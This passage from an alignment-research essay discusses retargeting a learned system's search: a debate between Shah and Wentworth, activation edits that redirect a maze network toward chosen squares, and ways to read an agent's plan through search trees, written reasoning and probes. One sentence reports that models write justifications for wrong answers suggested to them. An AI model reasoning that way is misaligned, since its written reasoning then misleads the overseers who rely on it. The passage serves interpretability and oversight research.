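Suppose a system generates ten plans and picks the one that best suits its goal. If each plan has a 50% chance of suiting the goal, at least one will suit it 99.9% of the time. If someone then changes the goal, and only one in 1,000 of the plans the system generates suits the new one, it will have a good plan to choose from only about 1% of the time.

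Agents that propose target states and then plan how to reach them have a related problem because the target may be wrong before planning starts. Zhao notes that an evaluator that rejects bad targets reduces this problem. But judging a target requires knowing what the agent can reach and how, so the evaluator must also generalize to new situations.

Shah also argued that the heuristics that make a search fast are often specific to its goal. Wentworth answered with the argument from the previous section that general methods can produce new ones. Shah then asked what would be left to retarget in a system that already constantly sets new problems for its own search. Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost problem. In the earlier example of a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, developers would replace Seattle as the destination but leave the search free to choose Sacramento, or any other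 place, as a step on the way.

Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design and that the objection about heuristics didn't clearly apply to it. Shah still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training and to rely little on search. The two also disagreed about people. Wentworth thought that someone with the right tools could retarget an adult's search, since people already take on tasks as varied as finding housing for 13 guests at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah thought doing so wouldn't be easy. Wentworth admitted that most people act from stored habits most of the time.

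Another comment under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* uses Stockfish as an example. If somebody changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but its rules for spotting winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Building replacements might take a new round of learning, and until then the program would be far weaker than one trained for the new goal. Wentworth replied that systems this specialised wouldn't be the general ones that pose most of the risk. His reply addresses the danger, but a general system may also rely on specialised parts for speed.

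### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues tried to change the goal inside their maze network without retraining it. Among 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, they found 11 that tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the point where the routes separate changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the preferred move changed in only 11%.

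They then set one of 32,768 numbers to a high value, at a chosen place in one channel. The network often went towards that place and ignored the real cheese. They measured how well this worked by calculating the average probability per step (a geometric mean) that the network would move along the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, though it could often recover from a mistake.

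Moving the cheese itself worked better than either change, so other parts of the network must also track it. The changes worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. One would expect this from Shah's objection, since the rest of the network still favoured the old destination.

However, nobody has shown that this network searches, so the experiment tests a change to a goal representation, not Wentworth's full proposal. The Sokoban agent has something much closer to a search, but its objective seems to be spread across many weights, so there may be no single place to write in a new goal. Bush and colleagues made that agent take a different route by changing its plan, but it still pushed boxes onto the same targets.

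### Where can people read the plan?

A handcrafted tree search leaves the most complete record. In the AlphaZero example with moves A, B and C, the record shows that B was gaining visits because its average value was higher than A's. It also shows what determined the move, since the program chooses from the visit counts. But it doesn't explain why the network valued a position at 0.56. KataGo's tree would show a high value for a group of stones that is about to die, and only someone who already knew the group was dying would recognise the mistake. MuZero's tree is harder to read because its later states are a learned model's internal numbers instead of board positions.

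Written reasoning is the easiest to read, but it may not show how a model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues noted in 2026, for example, that models can write justifications for wrong answers suggested to them. Still, Corrêa and colleagues used written reasoning to tell when Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked out what the disguised names stood for.

The text is probably a better guide when a problem needs more consecutive steps than the model can do in one pass, because the model then has to use the text for some of them. Editing the text is one way to check whether the model's choice depends on it. Suppose a model looking for the shortest route has written that the route through A is 2 km and the route through B is 4 km. If someone changes the 4 to a 1 and the model now chooses B, its choice depends on the text. If it still chooses A, it may have computed the answer earlier, or it may have detected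 that the new total was wrong.

A plan held only in activations is the hardest to find. Bush and colleagues could detect only the movements they had trained their probes to detect. Mini and colleagues examined all 128 channels at one point in the network and still missed some of the mechanisms that tracked the cheese. A plan that researchers do find may not determine what the agent does, as in the chess puzzles where a preference for safer moves outweighed the solution.

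Even a plan that is easy to read may not reveal the agent's goal. A planned route to a red door looks the same whether the agent is looking for doors or for red things. To tell these goals apart, a researcher has to paint the door blue, or make the equivalent change in the agent's activations, and see whether the plan changes.
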